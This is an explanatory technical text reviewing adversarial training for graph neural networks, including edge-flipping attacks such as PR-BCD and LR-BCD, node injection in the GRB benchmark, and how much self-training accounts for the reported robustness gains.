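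Yang and colleagues also compared PerturbEmbedding with earlier methods on a GCN. FLAG raised accuracy on Chameleon from 64.56% to 66.49%, left Cora almost unchanged at 87.48%, and lowered Citeseer from 76.68% to 75.48%. The Citeseer drop is within the noise, but Citeseer's features are word lists, so the result doesn't support the discrete-feature explanation either. A method labelled VAT in the table, apparently Feng and colleagues' graph adversarial training, raised accuracy on Cora by a point but lowered it on Squirrel from 50.72% to 27.91%, as one would expect from a penalty that forces linked nodes to agree. The PerturbEmbedding figures are the higher of its random and adversarial results on each graph, whereas every competitor has a single entry, so its lead is somewhat overstated.

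There is less evidence on performance under attack. Yang and colleagues added random edges to Citeseer and Chameleon, up to a rate of 30%, and report that every kind of random perturbation in training helped, with PerturbEmbedding ahead of the others. Random edges are a mild test because they are not chosen to do harm. The team also changed 5% of the edges in Cora, Citeseer and Chameleon with two real attacks, Metattack (a poisoning attack on the whole graph) and a version of PGD for edges. They published these results as charts without numerical values and did not state whether they computed the attacks against the defended networks. The paper therefore does not support a numerical ranking of feature, edge, weight and embedding perturbation under a strong attack.

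### Why small feature changes are not like a new edge

Suppose a node has $n$ neighbours whose features average $\mu$, and an attacker may change each neighbour's features by a vector $\delta_j$ of size at most $\eta$. By the triangle inequality, the average moves by at most

$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j\Big\|\le\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|\delta_j\|\le\eta,$$

however many neighbours there are. If the attacker instead links one new neighbour with features $x$, the earlier formula for one extra neighbour gives a shift of

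$$\frac{\|x-\mu\|}{n+1}.$$

The new edge therefore goes beyond anything the feature changes could do whenever $\|x-\mu\|>(n+1)\eta$.

In the earlier example, five neighbours had a mean of 1.0. FLAG's third copy, at step size 0.01, can change each feature by at most 0.03, so the mean stays between 0.97 and 1.03. The injected node at −8 moves the mean by 1.5, fifty times as far. Even a node at −0.9, the lowest value that Zheng and colleagues' sample configuration allows, moves it by 0.32. The target would need at least 63 neighbours for that node to move the mean by no more than 0.03. According to *Open Graph Benchmark*, the average degree is 13.7 on ogbn-arxiv and 50.5 on ogbn-products.

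With many features the comparison is less one-sided, because small changes can add up. If a linear classifier scores the average with 100 weights, all equal to 1, moving every feature by 0.03 can change the score by 3. A new neighbour that differs from the average by 1 in ten features changes the score of a node with four neighbours by at most 10/5 = 2, so a classifier that withstands the feature changes also withstands this edge. But if only those ten features have any weight, the feature changes can move the score by just 0.3, while the edge can still move it by 2. Training on features may even encourage weights to concentrate in this way. The worst feature change moves a linear classifier's score by $\eta\sum_k|w_k|$, and penalising the sum of absolute weights tends to leave a few large weights and many near zero.

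Unlike a feature change, a new edge in a GCN also raises the target's degree, which increases the divisor $\sqrt{d_id_j}$ for every existing neighbour. For a node with four neighbours, $d_i$ goes from 5 to 6 (counting the self-loop), and each existing neighbour's message loses about 9% of its weight.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, likewise argue that feature training is not sufficient against attacks on edges, because it perturbs each node separately and ignores how the nodes are connected. Wang, Liu and Hsieh (2019), in *GraphDefense*, claim the opposite, that for small perturbations training on features is equivalent to training on edges. Their argument drops the non-linearity from a two-layer GCN and asks which feature change $\delta$ has the same effect as a change $E$ to the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat A$. Setting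 $\hat A^2(X+\delta)=(\hat A+E)^2X$ gives

$$\delta=\hat A^{-2}(\hat A+E)^2X-X.$$

This $\delta$ exists only if $\hat A$ has an inverse, and if $\hat A$ is nearly singular, $\delta$ can be very large even when $E$ is small. The equivalence fails even for two nodes joined by a single edge. With self-links, both have degree 2, every entry of $\hat A$ is ½, and $\hat A$ has no inverse. Both nodes receive the same average whatever their features are, so no change to the features can make the network tell them apart, but deleting the edge can.

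## Adversarial training against changed edges

Training on small feature changes leaves many new edges uncovered, so the obvious alternative is to let the inner search change the edges. This is harder because edges are discrete and there are very many possible ones. A graph of $N$ nodes has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, which is 3.7 million on Cora. An attacker with a budget of 5% of Cora's edges may flip any 271 of these pairs (adding the edge if it is missing, deleting it if it exists), and there are more than $10^{1200}$ ways to choose them. The number of pairs grows with the square of $N$, reaching 14.3 billion on ogbn-arxiv, whereas the feature matrix grows only in proportion to $N$.

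### From edges to probabilities and back

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, dealt with the first difficulty by pretending for a while that edges are continuous. They give each pair of nodes a variable $s_{uv}$ that controls whether it flips:

$$A'_{uv}=A_{uv}+(1-2A_{uv})\,s_{uv}.$$

Setting $s_{uv}=1$ adds the edge between $u$ and $v$ if it is missing and removes it if it exists, while $s_{uv}=0$ changes nothing. The relaxation also allows every value in between, so $s_{uv}=0.3$ turns a missing edge into an edge of weight 0.3 and weakens an existing one to 0.7. A GCN can run on such a graph because its formula works for any non-negative weights. Backpropagation then gives a gradient for every pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge.

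The attack repeats the first two of the following steps, 200 times in one set of their experiments, and ends with the third.

1. **Gradient step.** Move every variable in the direction that raises the loss, which gives $a=s+\eta\nabla_s L$ for step size $\eta$.
2. **Projection.** Find the nearest point that respects the budget $\Delta$. This is $s_{uv}=\min\{1,\max\{0,\,a_{uv}-\mu\}\}$, with $\mu=0$ if the clipped values already sum to $\Delta$ or less. Otherwise $\mu$ is the number that makes them sum to exactly $\Delta$. The sum falls as $\mu$ rises, so repeatedly halving an interval finds it quickly.
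3. **Sampling.** Treat each $s_{uv}$ as the probability of flipping that pair, draw 20 random graphs, and keep the most damaging one that stays within the budget.

Suppose there are only four pairs, the budget is one flip, and the gradient step produces the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. They sum to 2.0, which is over the budget. Subtracting $\mu=0.3$ and clipping leaves 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, which sum to 1. A random draw then flips exactly one of the first two pairs with probability 52%, neither with probability 24% and both with probability 24%. The budget holds only on average during the search, but the attacker enforces it strictly in the final selection by discarding any draw that flips both pairs.

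With 5% of the edges changed, this attack lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 81.8% to 72.0% on Cora and from 71.1% to 64.0% on Citeseer. A greedy gradient attack on the same fixed GCN lowered accuracy to 74.8% on Cora and 65.4% on Citeseer. DICE, a simple heuristic that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, lowered accuracy on Cora only to 81.1%.

For adversarial training, Xu and colleagues ran 20 attack steps before each weight update. They increased the hidden layer from 16 to 32 units and trained for 1,000 iterations instead of the usual 200. They describe training the weights directly on the fractional graph, without the sampling step. The table gives their accuracies on Cora, with the training budget across the top and the attack budget down the side.

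| Attack budget | Ordinary training | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 81.9 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 78.7 |
| 5% | 72.1 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 73.5 |
| 10% | 67.3 | 67.9 | 73.6 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| 15% | 63.3 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 70.3 | 67.1 |
| 20% | 59.8 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 66.5 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that training with a 5% budget did not reduce accuracy on the clean graph and raised it by about six points under a 5% attack. They recommend a training budget of 10%, because larger budgets begin to lower clean accuracy, with a loss of 3.2 points at 20%.

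In the rest of the table, training at 5% helps by 5.9 points against a 5% attack but by only 0.6 against a 10% attack. Training at 20% gives less protection against a 5% attack than training at 5% does. A network that had learned to discount false edges in general should keep more of this advantage when the attacker adds more edges. The network may instead have adapted to the particular graphs that the attack produces at one budget, since the attacks in training and testing start from the same graph.

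### Searching a random block at a time

The second difficulty, the number of node pairs, is mostly a memory problem. At four bytes per entry, the full adjacency matrix takes 1.56 GB for Pubmed, 115 GB for ogbn-arxiv and 24 TB for ogbn-products. Stored as lists of existing edges, the same graphs take 1.8 MB, 23 MB and 2.5 GB. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports these figures and puts the total memory for attacking even Pubmed with the dense matrix at about 20 GB.

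Their own attack, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on only a small random set of pairs at a time. It draws a block of $b$ pairs, sets their flip probabilities to zero, and applies the same gradient step and projection as before to those pairs alone. The projection pushes many of the probabilities back to zero. PR-BCD replaces these pairs with new random ones and keeps the others at their current values. If more than half of the block is still above zero, it drops the pairs with the lowest values until half the block is free. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing new pairs and refines the ones it has. According to *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), it then samples several graphs from the probabilities and returns the one that does the most damage.

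Memory now depends on $b$ instead of $N^2$. On ogbn-arxiv, Gosch and colleagues use blocks of 3 million pairs, or 0.02% of the total. Even if each of their 400 rounds used a new block, the attack would examine only about 8% of all pairs. The attack can still work because it only has to find enough harmful edges, not the most harmful ones. On Cora-ML with $\varepsilon=0.1$, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while the dense attack reduced it to 66.2%. On ogbn-arxiv, training a network and attacking it took under two minutes in total. On ogbn-products, changing roughly 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 60%, about what a network that ignores edges achieves.

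Geisler and colleagues also changed what the attack maximises. Cross-entropy, $-\log p$ for the probability $p$ of the true class, keeps growing as $p$ approaches zero. An attack on many nodes at once therefore spends much of its budget on nodes that are already wrong. Lowering $p$ from 0.10 to 0.01 at a misclassified node raises the loss by 2.3. In a two-class problem, lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 raises the loss by only 0.2, although this is the change that costs the network a correct answer. Their replacement is

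$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq y} z_c-z_y\Big),$$

where $z_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ before the softmax and $y$ is the true class. This function is steepest where the two scores are equal and nearly flat far from that point in either direction, so the attack concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary. Geisler and colleagues report that a better loss can double the strength of an attack. Xu and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, so their networks probably practised against a weaker opponent than the same budget allows.

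PR-BCD is an approximation. It computes gradients on graphs with fractional edges, and the loss may rise less when each edge must be either present or absent, so Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the gap between the two losses. PR-BCD also needs the graph neural network to be at least approximately differentiable.

### A limit for each node

When Gosch and colleagues attacked a self-trained GCN on Cora-ML with PR-BCD, many of the nodes whose predictions flipped had more changed edges than they originally had neighbours. Changes this large cast doubt on whether the original labels still apply. They also affect adversarial training, because a network trained against an attacker who can replace a node's whole neighbourhood does best by ignoring the neighbours.

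Their attack LR-BCD (the L stands for "locally constrained") enforces the local budget mentioned earlier. A node of degree $d_u$ may have at most $\lfloor d_u/2\rfloor$ changed edges on most graphs, and at most $\lfloor d_u/4\rfloor$ on ogbn-arxiv. The search differs from PR-BCD only in the projection. Subtracting one number $\mu$ from every value no longer works, because each edge counts against the limits of two nodes, and finding the exact nearest point takes a lot of computation. LR-BCD instead sorts the pairs by value and goes down the list, accepting each change that fits within the total budget and both nodes' limits. With the per-node limits switched off, this greedy version was about as strong as PR-BCD on Cora-ML, so when LR-BCD does less damage, the cause is mainly the limits rather than the cruder projection.

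Rounding down makes the limits stricter. A node with two or three neighbours can have at most one changed edge, and a node with one neighbour can have none, so the attacker can reach it only by changing edges further away. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours. LR-BCD's limits therefore partly or wholly protect the low-degree nodes whose predictions are otherwise easiest to flip. On Citeseer with $\varepsilon=0.25$, a GCN has 45.3% accuracy under LR-BCD but only 38.0% under PR-BCD, so accuracies under the two attacks should not be ranked together.

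### Perfect robustness from memory

One objection to transductive evasion tests is that a defender can score perfectly by remembering the clean graph. In their main argument, Gosch and colleagues turn this objection into two propositions about adversarial training.

Let $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f)$ be the number of test nodes that $f$ misclassifies on the clean graph $G$, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f)$ be the number it misclassifies on the worst permitted graph in $\mathcal{B}(G)$. Take any trained network $f$ and build a new one, $\tilde f$, that stores $G$ and puts it in place of whatever graph arrives:

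$$\tilde f(G')=f(G)\quad\text{for every } G'\in\mathcal{B}(G).$$

The attacker has no influence on the output of $\tilde f$. Its predictions under attack are the same as its predictions on the clean graph, which are also those of $f$. This gives Proposition 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f)=\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(\tilde f)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f).$$

Any network, however fragile, has a version with perfect robustness and no loss of clean accuracy.

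Proposition 2 adds that this trick is the best possible answer to the problem that adversarial training tries to solve. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights with the fewest errors on the clean test nodes. The attacker may always leave the graph alone, so $G$ itself belongs to $\mathcal{B}(G)$, and no network can make fewer errors in the worst case than on the clean graph. For any weights $\theta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_{\theta^*})\;=\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*}).$$

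Proposition 1 is the last step in showing that no choice of weights can do better under attack than a network that is trained without an adversary and has a copy of the clean graph. A transductive test cannot distinguish a defence that has learned to resist attacks from one that has memorised the clean graph.

The propositions prove only that this solution exists. Real networks might never find it, since a GCN has no component for storing a graph. Gosch and colleagues tested this by training a GPRGNN (the network with a learnable weight $\gamma_k$ for each neighbourhood distance) transductively on Cora, with self-training, against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contains. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph, 81.4% after PR-BCD had changed that many edges, and 80.6% under the most damaging of the four attacks they tried. Results on Citeseer and Cora-ML were similar.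 A GCN with the same training deteriorated rapidly.

Self-training lets a model memorise information from the clean graph, because the labels it assigns to the test nodes (pseudo-labels) come from that graph. A GPRGNN can learn to ignore the edges and associate each node's features with its pseudo-label. Changing the edges does not affect this association, and the model is tested on the same nodes. A GCN averages over neighbours whatever its weights are, so it cannot exploit the leaked information as fully.

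In an inductive test, the defender has no clean copy of the new nodes' edges to restore, so neither proposition holds. If the graph has only grown, the defender could still remember the edges among the old nodes and keep part of the advantage. But that advantage no longer covers the edges that connect the test nodes to the rest of the graph, which are the most direct way to change the test nodes' labels.

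### How much of the gain was self-training

The second part of the criticism is that the improvements came mostly from self-training. Gosch and colleagues repeated Xu and colleagues' transductive set-up on Cora, training a GCN in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, self-training, and the last two combined. Under a PGD attack on 10% of the edges, self-training produced most of the gain in robust accuracy. Adding adversarial training brought only a little more, and adversarial training on its own could even reduce robustness. The pattern held for other architectures, for a 5% budget and on Citeseer.

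Self-training remains useful when the test nodes are unseen during training. In Gosch and colleagues' inductive experiments, each class has 20 labelled training nodes, a tenth of all nodes form the test set, and most of the rest are available as unlabelled training nodes. On Citeseer, which has roughly 2,100 nodes, pseudo-labels raise the number of training labels from 120 to almost 1,800. The extra labels would probably help any network, attacked or not.

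The next table shows the separate effects of the two ingredients on a GPRGNN. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under an adaptive PR-BCD attack with $\varepsilon=0.25$. Adversarial training also used PR-BCD, with $\varepsilon=0.2$.

| Graph | Ordinary | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 74.2 / 45.9 | 73.7 / 57.6 | 72.6 / 64.3 |
| Cora | 81.8 / 52.0 | 82.7 / 60.8 | 79.9 / 66.3 |
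| Cora-ML | 83.5 / 46.6 | 84.6 / 54.9 | 82.5 / 69.0 |
| Pubmed | 78.8 / 42.7 | 79.1 / 50.8 | 80.4 / 68.8 |

On Cora, self-training and adversarial training together raise robust accuracy from 52.0% to 66.3% and lower clean accuracy from 81.8% to 79.9%. Self-training alone provides 8.8 of the 14.3 points gained in robust accuracy, and it also raises clean accuracy. Adding adversarial training to the self-trained network raises robust accuracy by another 5.5 points but lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Self-training also accounts for more than half of the robust improvement on Citeseer, but adversarial training contributes the larger share on Cora-ML (14.1 points) and Pubmed (18.0 points).

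These are means over three random splits, and the standard errors for clean accuracy are mostly between one and four points, so a drop of one or two points on a single graph is uncertain. The gains in robust accuracy on Cora-ML and Pubmed are too large for this uncertainty to matter. Lee and Park later found that adversarial training did not further improve a self-trained GCN, but this does not contradict those gains because they used a different network.

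### Networks that can change how they pass messages

Gosch and colleagues attribute the weak results on GCNs to the fixed filter, which leaves adversarial training little to adjust. The learned coefficients of a GPRGNN combine into a single matrix,

$$T=\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\hat A^k,$$

whose entry $T_{uv}$ measures how strongly node $v$ influences node $u$. If one-step neighbours turn out to be unreliable under attack, training can lower $\gamma_1$. Gosch and colleagues call the result robust diffusion. ChebNetII, a second network of this kind, learns the coefficients of Chebyshev polynomials instead of plain powers.

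Their tables allow a fairly direct test of this explanation. The figures below show how many percentage points of robust accuracy adversarial training with PR-BCD adds over self-training alone, again under PR-BCD attacks with $\varepsilon=0.25$.

| Network | Message passing | Citeseer | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | fixed | −1.7 | +0.4 |
| APPNP | fixed | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| GAT | learned attention | +11.8 | +16.9 |
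| ChebNetII | learned filter | +9.4 | +3.0 |
| GPRGNN | learned filter | +6.7 | +5.5 |

Adversarial training improves all three flexible networks but gives the fixed ones essentially nothing. ChebNetII's three-point gain on Cora is small compared with the variation between splits. The GAT gains most because its accuracy starts much lower, and it still ends below the GPRGNN on both graphs.

The result Gosch and colleagues feature most prominently is on Citeseer under LR-BCD with $\varepsilon=0.25$. An ordinary GCN has 72.0% clean accuracy and 45.3% under attack, while a GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD has 73.7% and 70.1%. The two models differ in architecture and self-training as well as adversarial training. An ordinary GPRGNN already reaches 74.2% and 50.8%, and a self-trained one 73.7% and 63.7%. Adversarial training therefore accounts for 6.4 of the 24.8 points gained under attack. It appears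 not to reduce clean accuracy in this case, but the 1.7-point clean gain over the GCN comes from the other changes.

On Squirrel, where neighbours mostly belong to different classes, there is a clean cost and less certainty about the benefit. Training a GPRGNN against LR-BCD lowered clean accuracy from 40.0% to 37.8% and raised accuracy under LR-BCD with $\varepsilon=0.25$ from 28.4% to 33.8%. The standard errors of the last two figures are 5.1 and 3.7 points, so the gain of 5.4 could be chance. Under PR-BCD the gain was larger, from 15.3% to 28.9%, but the second figure has a standard error of 9.1. An ordinary GCN was the most accurate of the three on the clean graph, at 42.0%, and collapsed to 6.9% under PR-BCD. (Gosch and colleagues removed duplicate nodes from Squirrel, so these figures are not comparable with results on the 5,201-node version.)

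ogbn-arxiv provides the cleanest comparison, because all its training nodes have labels and self-training has nothing to add. It is also the least favourable to adversarial training. The training budget there was 5% of the edges. For the GPRGNN, training against LR-BCD lowered clean accuracy from 71.9% to 70.9% and raised accuracy under LR-BCD with $\varepsilon=0.1$ from 52.3% to 53.5%. Under PR-BCD with the same budget, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 48.4%. Training against PR-BCD itself made matters worse, with 70.3% on the clean graph and 44.4% under PR-BCD. Here the fixed network benefited more. APPNP lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy when trained against LR-BCD and gained 5.6 under that attack.

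Gosch and colleagues suggest that the graph's different structure is responsible, noting that changes amounting to only 1% or 2% of its edges are enough for an effective attack. The search during training may also have been too short, at 20 rounds compared with 400 in the test. If it used the same blocks of 3 million pairs, it covered at most 0.4% of all pairs before each weight update, and a network trained against a weak attack is unlikely to learn to resist a strong one. Still, they show that the approach is feasible on a graph of this size, using under 20 GB of memory and about ten seconds per epoch. The strongest training budget in their plot also doubled the number of changes LR-BCD needs to push accuracy below that of a network without edges.

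### When the network stops using the graph

The coefficients $\gamma_k$ show what adversarial training changed. After training against PR-BCD, with no limit per node, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ dominate on all four citation graphs that Gosch and colleagues examined, while $\gamma_4$ is smaller and the odd coefficients are close to zero. $\gamma_0$ weights a node's own features. Two steps along the edges can lead to a neighbour and back, so the $\gamma_2$ term also carries much information about the node itself, whereas an odd number of steps carries mostly information about other nodes. On Karate Club, a social network small enough to draw the whole matrix $T$, almost no influence between nodes remained after training against PR-BCD. After training against LR-BCD, $T$ still followed the edges.

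An edge-blind network is one endpoint of the trade-off described at the start, so it makes sense that training against an attacker with unlimited local power moves a network towards it. Yet the GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD has 79.9% clean accuracy on Cora, while Kipf and Welling's network without edges had 55.1%. Part of the reason must be that the GPRGNN still uses the edges to some extent, since it loses 13.6 points under attack and an edge-blind network would lose none. The rest is probably due to self-training again. The pseudo-labels come from a first network that did use the edges, so they pass some information from the graph to the second network. They also give it many times more examples from which to learn the relation between features and labels. Ignoring edges should lower clean accuracy more where unlabelled training nodes are scarce.

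The choice between the two training attacks affects the test results less than one would expect from the coefficients. On Citeseer, the network trained against a given attack is the more accurate one under that attack. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, accuracy under LR-BCD is 70.1% after training against LR-BCD and 68.5% after training against PR-BCD, while accuracy under PR-BCD is 60.9% and 64.3% respectively. On Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed, training against PR-BCD gives higher robust accuracy under both attacks, though the margins under LR-BCD are only about two points. LR-BCD's limit per node keeps clean accuracy higher, by 2.5 points on Cora, 0.8 on Cora-ML and 0.1 on Pubmed.

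Gosch and colleagues also report certified accuracy, which does not depend on the strength of any attack. They compute it with sparse smoothing, which runs the network on 100,000 randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a statistical bound guarantees (at a 5% significance level) that a given number of edge changes cannot overturn it. On Citeseer, the GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD was correct and certified against three added edges for 69.1% of the nodes, compared with 44.1% for an ordinary GPRGNN and 1.7% for a GCN.

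These guarantees apply to the voting ensemble, which classifies drastically altered copies of the graph. Each copy loses 60% of its edges and gains every missing edge with probability 1%. On a graph with about 2,100 nodes and 3,700 edges, this leaves about 1,500 real edges and 22,000 false ones. A network can only classify such copies well if it relies mainly on each node's own features, and the GCN's ensemble has just 38.3% accuracy before any attack. High certified accuracy is therefore good evidence that a network withstands false edges, but not that it still makes good use of real ones.

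### Perturbing the spectrum, detecting edges and measuring energy

Some methods avoid the search over individual edges. Spectral adversarial training, by Li and colleagues, approximates the matrix that represents the graph as $U_r\Lambda_rU_r^\top$, built from its $r$ largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. It then applies ordinary continuous adversarial training to this approximation, perturbing the entries of $U_r$ and $\Lambda_r$, which are real numbers, in the direction that raises the loss. Two extra terms in the training objective penalise the resulting changes in the output. Li and colleagues argue that this takes less computation than generating edges, and that a network trained on one kind of edge attack may not be robust to others.

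They report better robustness for three architectures on four graphs, with no loss of clean accuracy or training speed. According to Gosch and colleagues' survey of the literature, however, the tests were transductive, and in that setting even perfect robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. The perturbations are also not graphs. A small change to an eigenvector spreads over many entries of the matrix, whereas an attacker makes a few large changes. An attacker who knows the defence could choose the edges that alter the leading eigenvectors most. To show that spectral perturbations are an adequate substitute for changed edges, the defence would have to resist that attacker.

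GOOD-AT (2024) instead uses adversarial edges to train a detector. It treats them as out-of-distribution examples, meaning inputs that do not come from the process that produced the original graph, and the detector learns to tell them apart from genuine edges. The detector removes suspicious edges before the classifier uses the graph, so the classifier itself is not trained to rely less on neighbouring nodes. Any loss of clean accuracy comes instead from the detector's mistakes, because each genuine edge it removes takes information away from the classifier. The evaluation includes adaptive attacks designed to evade the detector, but evasion tends to weaken an attack because edges that look genuine tend to do less damage.

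Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, keep the search for a perturbed graph but give it a second goal. They noticed that as an attack on Cora or Citeseer grows stronger, certain singular values of the adjacency matrix increase. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions.) They call the sum of the values in a chosen range the graph subspace energy,

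$$\mathrm{GSE}(A)=\sum_{i=k_1+1}^{k_2}\sigma_i(A),$$

with $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and solve

$$\min_\theta\max_{\tilde A\in\mathcal{B}(A)}\big\{L(\theta,\tilde A)+\lambda\,\mathrm{GSE}(\tilde A)\big\}.$$

Their method, AT-GSE, raises the energy by adding a constant $\alpha$ to each singular value in the range. A matrix inequality limits how far $\Delta$ changed entries can move the singular values, which suggests $\alpha\le\sqrt{\Delta/N}$. With one changed entry for every ten nodes, $\alpha$ is at most about 0.32. Computing all singular values is slow on large graphs, so Liu and colleagues use two approximations, one for training against LR-BCD and one for PR-BCD.

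Liu and colleagues test inductively on seven graphs, including heterophilic ones, and report higher accuracy than earlier adversarial training both under attack and on clean graphs. PR-BCD and LR-BCD are demanding tests only when they are adaptive. The clean gain is unusual and has no obvious cause. Liu and colleagues call the energy term a regulariser, but it depends only on the graph and not on the weights $\theta$, so it can affect the network only by influencing which perturbed graphs it trains on. If high-energy graphs do improve clean accuracy, they must be acting as a form of data augmentation, much as FLAG's perturbed features do.

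## Layer normalisation and adversarial training against injected nodes

Unlike an attacker who only adds edges, one who injects nodes can choose the features of the target's new neighbours and tune them to do as much harm as possible. For their Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB), Zheng and colleagues adapted two general techniques to this threat. Layer normalisation limits how large a node's vector can be, and adversarial training adds injected nodes to the graph during training.

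### What normalisation does to a vector

Layer normalisation came from work on recurrent networks, where it keeps the hidden values in a stable range. For a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, it computes their mean and standard deviation,

$$m=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}h_k,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}(h_k-m)^2},$$

and replaces each entry by

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_k=g_k\,\frac{h_k-m}{s}+b_k,$$

where $g_k$ and $b_k$ are trainable and the same for every node. The mean and standard deviation come from one node's own vector, so its neighbours have no effect on them. Zheng and colleagues apply the operation to the input features and again after every graph convolution except the last. On their version of Cora, this adds 860 trainable numbers to a GCN that has 28,167.

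Leaving out the trainable rescaling, the squared length of the result is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{(h_k-m)^2}{s^2}=\frac{d\,s^2}{s^2}=d,$$

so every normalised vector has length $\sqrt d$ (unless all its entries are equal, in which case it becomes zero). Two such vectors are at most $2\sqrt d$ apart. If a node averages $n$ neighbours with equal weights, one injected neighbour can therefore move the average by at most $2\sqrt d/(n+1)$, whereas without normalisation there is no limit. The trainable $g_k$ stretch the vectors of all nodes by the same factors, so they change the size of this limit but do not remove it.

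For example, the vector (1, 2, 6) has mean 3 and standard deviation 2.16, so layer normalisation turns it into (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). Multiplying the original vector by 10 gives (10, 20, 60), with mean 30 and standard deviation 21.6, which normalises to the same result. An attacker therefore gains nothing by making an injected node's features ten times larger.

But the attacker can still choose the vector's direction. The vector (6, 2, 1) is the same size as (1, 2, 6), and normalisation turns it into (1.39, −0.46, −0.93). Suppose that the classifier subtracts the first entry from the third and assigns the correct class if the result is positive. A genuine neighbour with features (2, 7, 3) becomes (−0.93, 1.39, −0.46) and contributes +0.46, while the injected (6, 2, 1) contributes −2.31. One injected node of ordinary size therefore cancels the contributions of five genuine neighbours of this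 kind.

More generally, let $\theta$ be the angle between the genuine neighbours' normalised vectors and the direction that the classifier rewards. If $k$ injected vectors point exactly the opposite way, they outvote $n$ genuine ones whenever

$$k>n\cos\theta.$$

When a node's genuine neighbours strongly support the correct class, $\cos\theta$ is close to 1 and the attacker needs to inject about as many neighbours as the node already has. A single injected neighbour may be enough if that support is weak.

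GRB also restricts the size of injected features, so layer normalisation has less to correct than it would against an unrestricted attacker. GRB's preprocessing turns a feature one standard deviation from the mean into ±0.5, and on the largest graph it limits injected features to between −0.93 and 0.93. An injected node with every feature at the limit therefore has a feature vector only about twice as long as a typical node's. Normalisation could matter more in the hidden layers, where the weights can stretch some directions much more than others.

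### Injecting nodes during training

Zheng and colleagues' adversarial training uses the same min-max idea as training on changed features or edges, but its inner search adds nodes.

1. Train the network for a few iterations on the clean training graph.
2. Attach new nodes to the training nodes, and move the new nodes' features by a few gradient-sign steps in the direction that raises the training nodes' loss.
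3. Update the weights to lower this loss. The injected nodes influence their neighbours' predictions but do not have a loss of their own.
4. Discard the injected nodes and repeat from the second step with the new weights, until the loss converges.

The largest graph is grb-aminer, a citation network with 659,574 papers, 2.9 million edges and 18 classes. Each training iteration on this graph injects 500 nodes with up to 100 edges each and adjusts their features in ten steps of size 0.01, so a feature can move by at most 0.1 from its starting value. The gradient-based attacks in the test take 5,000 steps of the same size and can reach any permitted value, so the attack used in training is much weaker than those used in testing. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless found that this training also protected against attacks that were not used in training.

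### How the benchmark tests the defences

GRB's injection tests are inductive, black-box and evasion only, so the defender has not seen the test nodes and the attacker does not know the defence. To build the test sets, Zheng and colleagues rank all nodes by degree, set aside the lowest and highest 5%, and divide the rest into three equal groups. From each group they draw a test set containing 10% of the graph's nodes. On grb-aminer, the average degrees of these three sets are 2.0, 5.1 and 13.3. They use the remaining nodes for training (60% of the graph) and validation (10%).

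The strongest of the five injection attacks on this graph is the topological defective graph injection attack, which Zou, Zheng and colleagues introduced in *TDGIA* (2021). It adds nodes in batches until it has used up the budget. For each batch, it scores every target by how vulnerable its position in the graph makes it and links the new nodes to the highest-scoring targets. It then optimises the new nodes' features to lower the accuracy of a surrogate model. In GRB the surrogate is always an undefended GCN.

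On grb-aminer, TDGIA may inject 500 nodes with up to 100 edges each when it attacks only the lowest-degree third of the test nodes. That is at most 50,000 edges for about 66,000 targets, or fewer than one per target. The following accuracies are for a GAT, which computes attention weights for each node's neighbours.

| Version of the GAT | All test nodes, clean | All test nodes, TDGIA | Lowest-degree third, clean | Lowest-degree third, TDGIA |
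|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.02 | 56.63 | 59.88 | 42.40 |
| Layer normalisation | 68.47 | 59.69 | 60.78 | 43.93 |
| Adversarial training | 67.93 | 67.69 | 59.67 | 59.54 |

Adversarial training prevents almost all of the damage and lowers clean accuracy by 0.09 points. It raises accuracy under attack by 17 points on the lowest-degree third of nodes. The highest-degree third needed little defence, since the attack only lowered the ordinary GAT's accuracy there from 75.76% to 75.03%.

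Normalisation helps far less. Its gain of 3.06 points over all test nodes is unreliable, because the ordinary GAT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.75 points over ten repetitions of the attack. The 1.53-point gain on the lowest-degree third exceeds the variation between repetitions on those nodes, but it is small and does not extend to most of the other attacks. The normalised GAT scored 56.13% on this third under SPEIT, the winning entry in a 2020 competition on attacking graphs, while the ordinary GAT scored 57.36%. The normalised GAT was also about 1.4 points behind under two simpler gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD. Of these other attacks, it was ahead only under the one that gave injected nodes random features.

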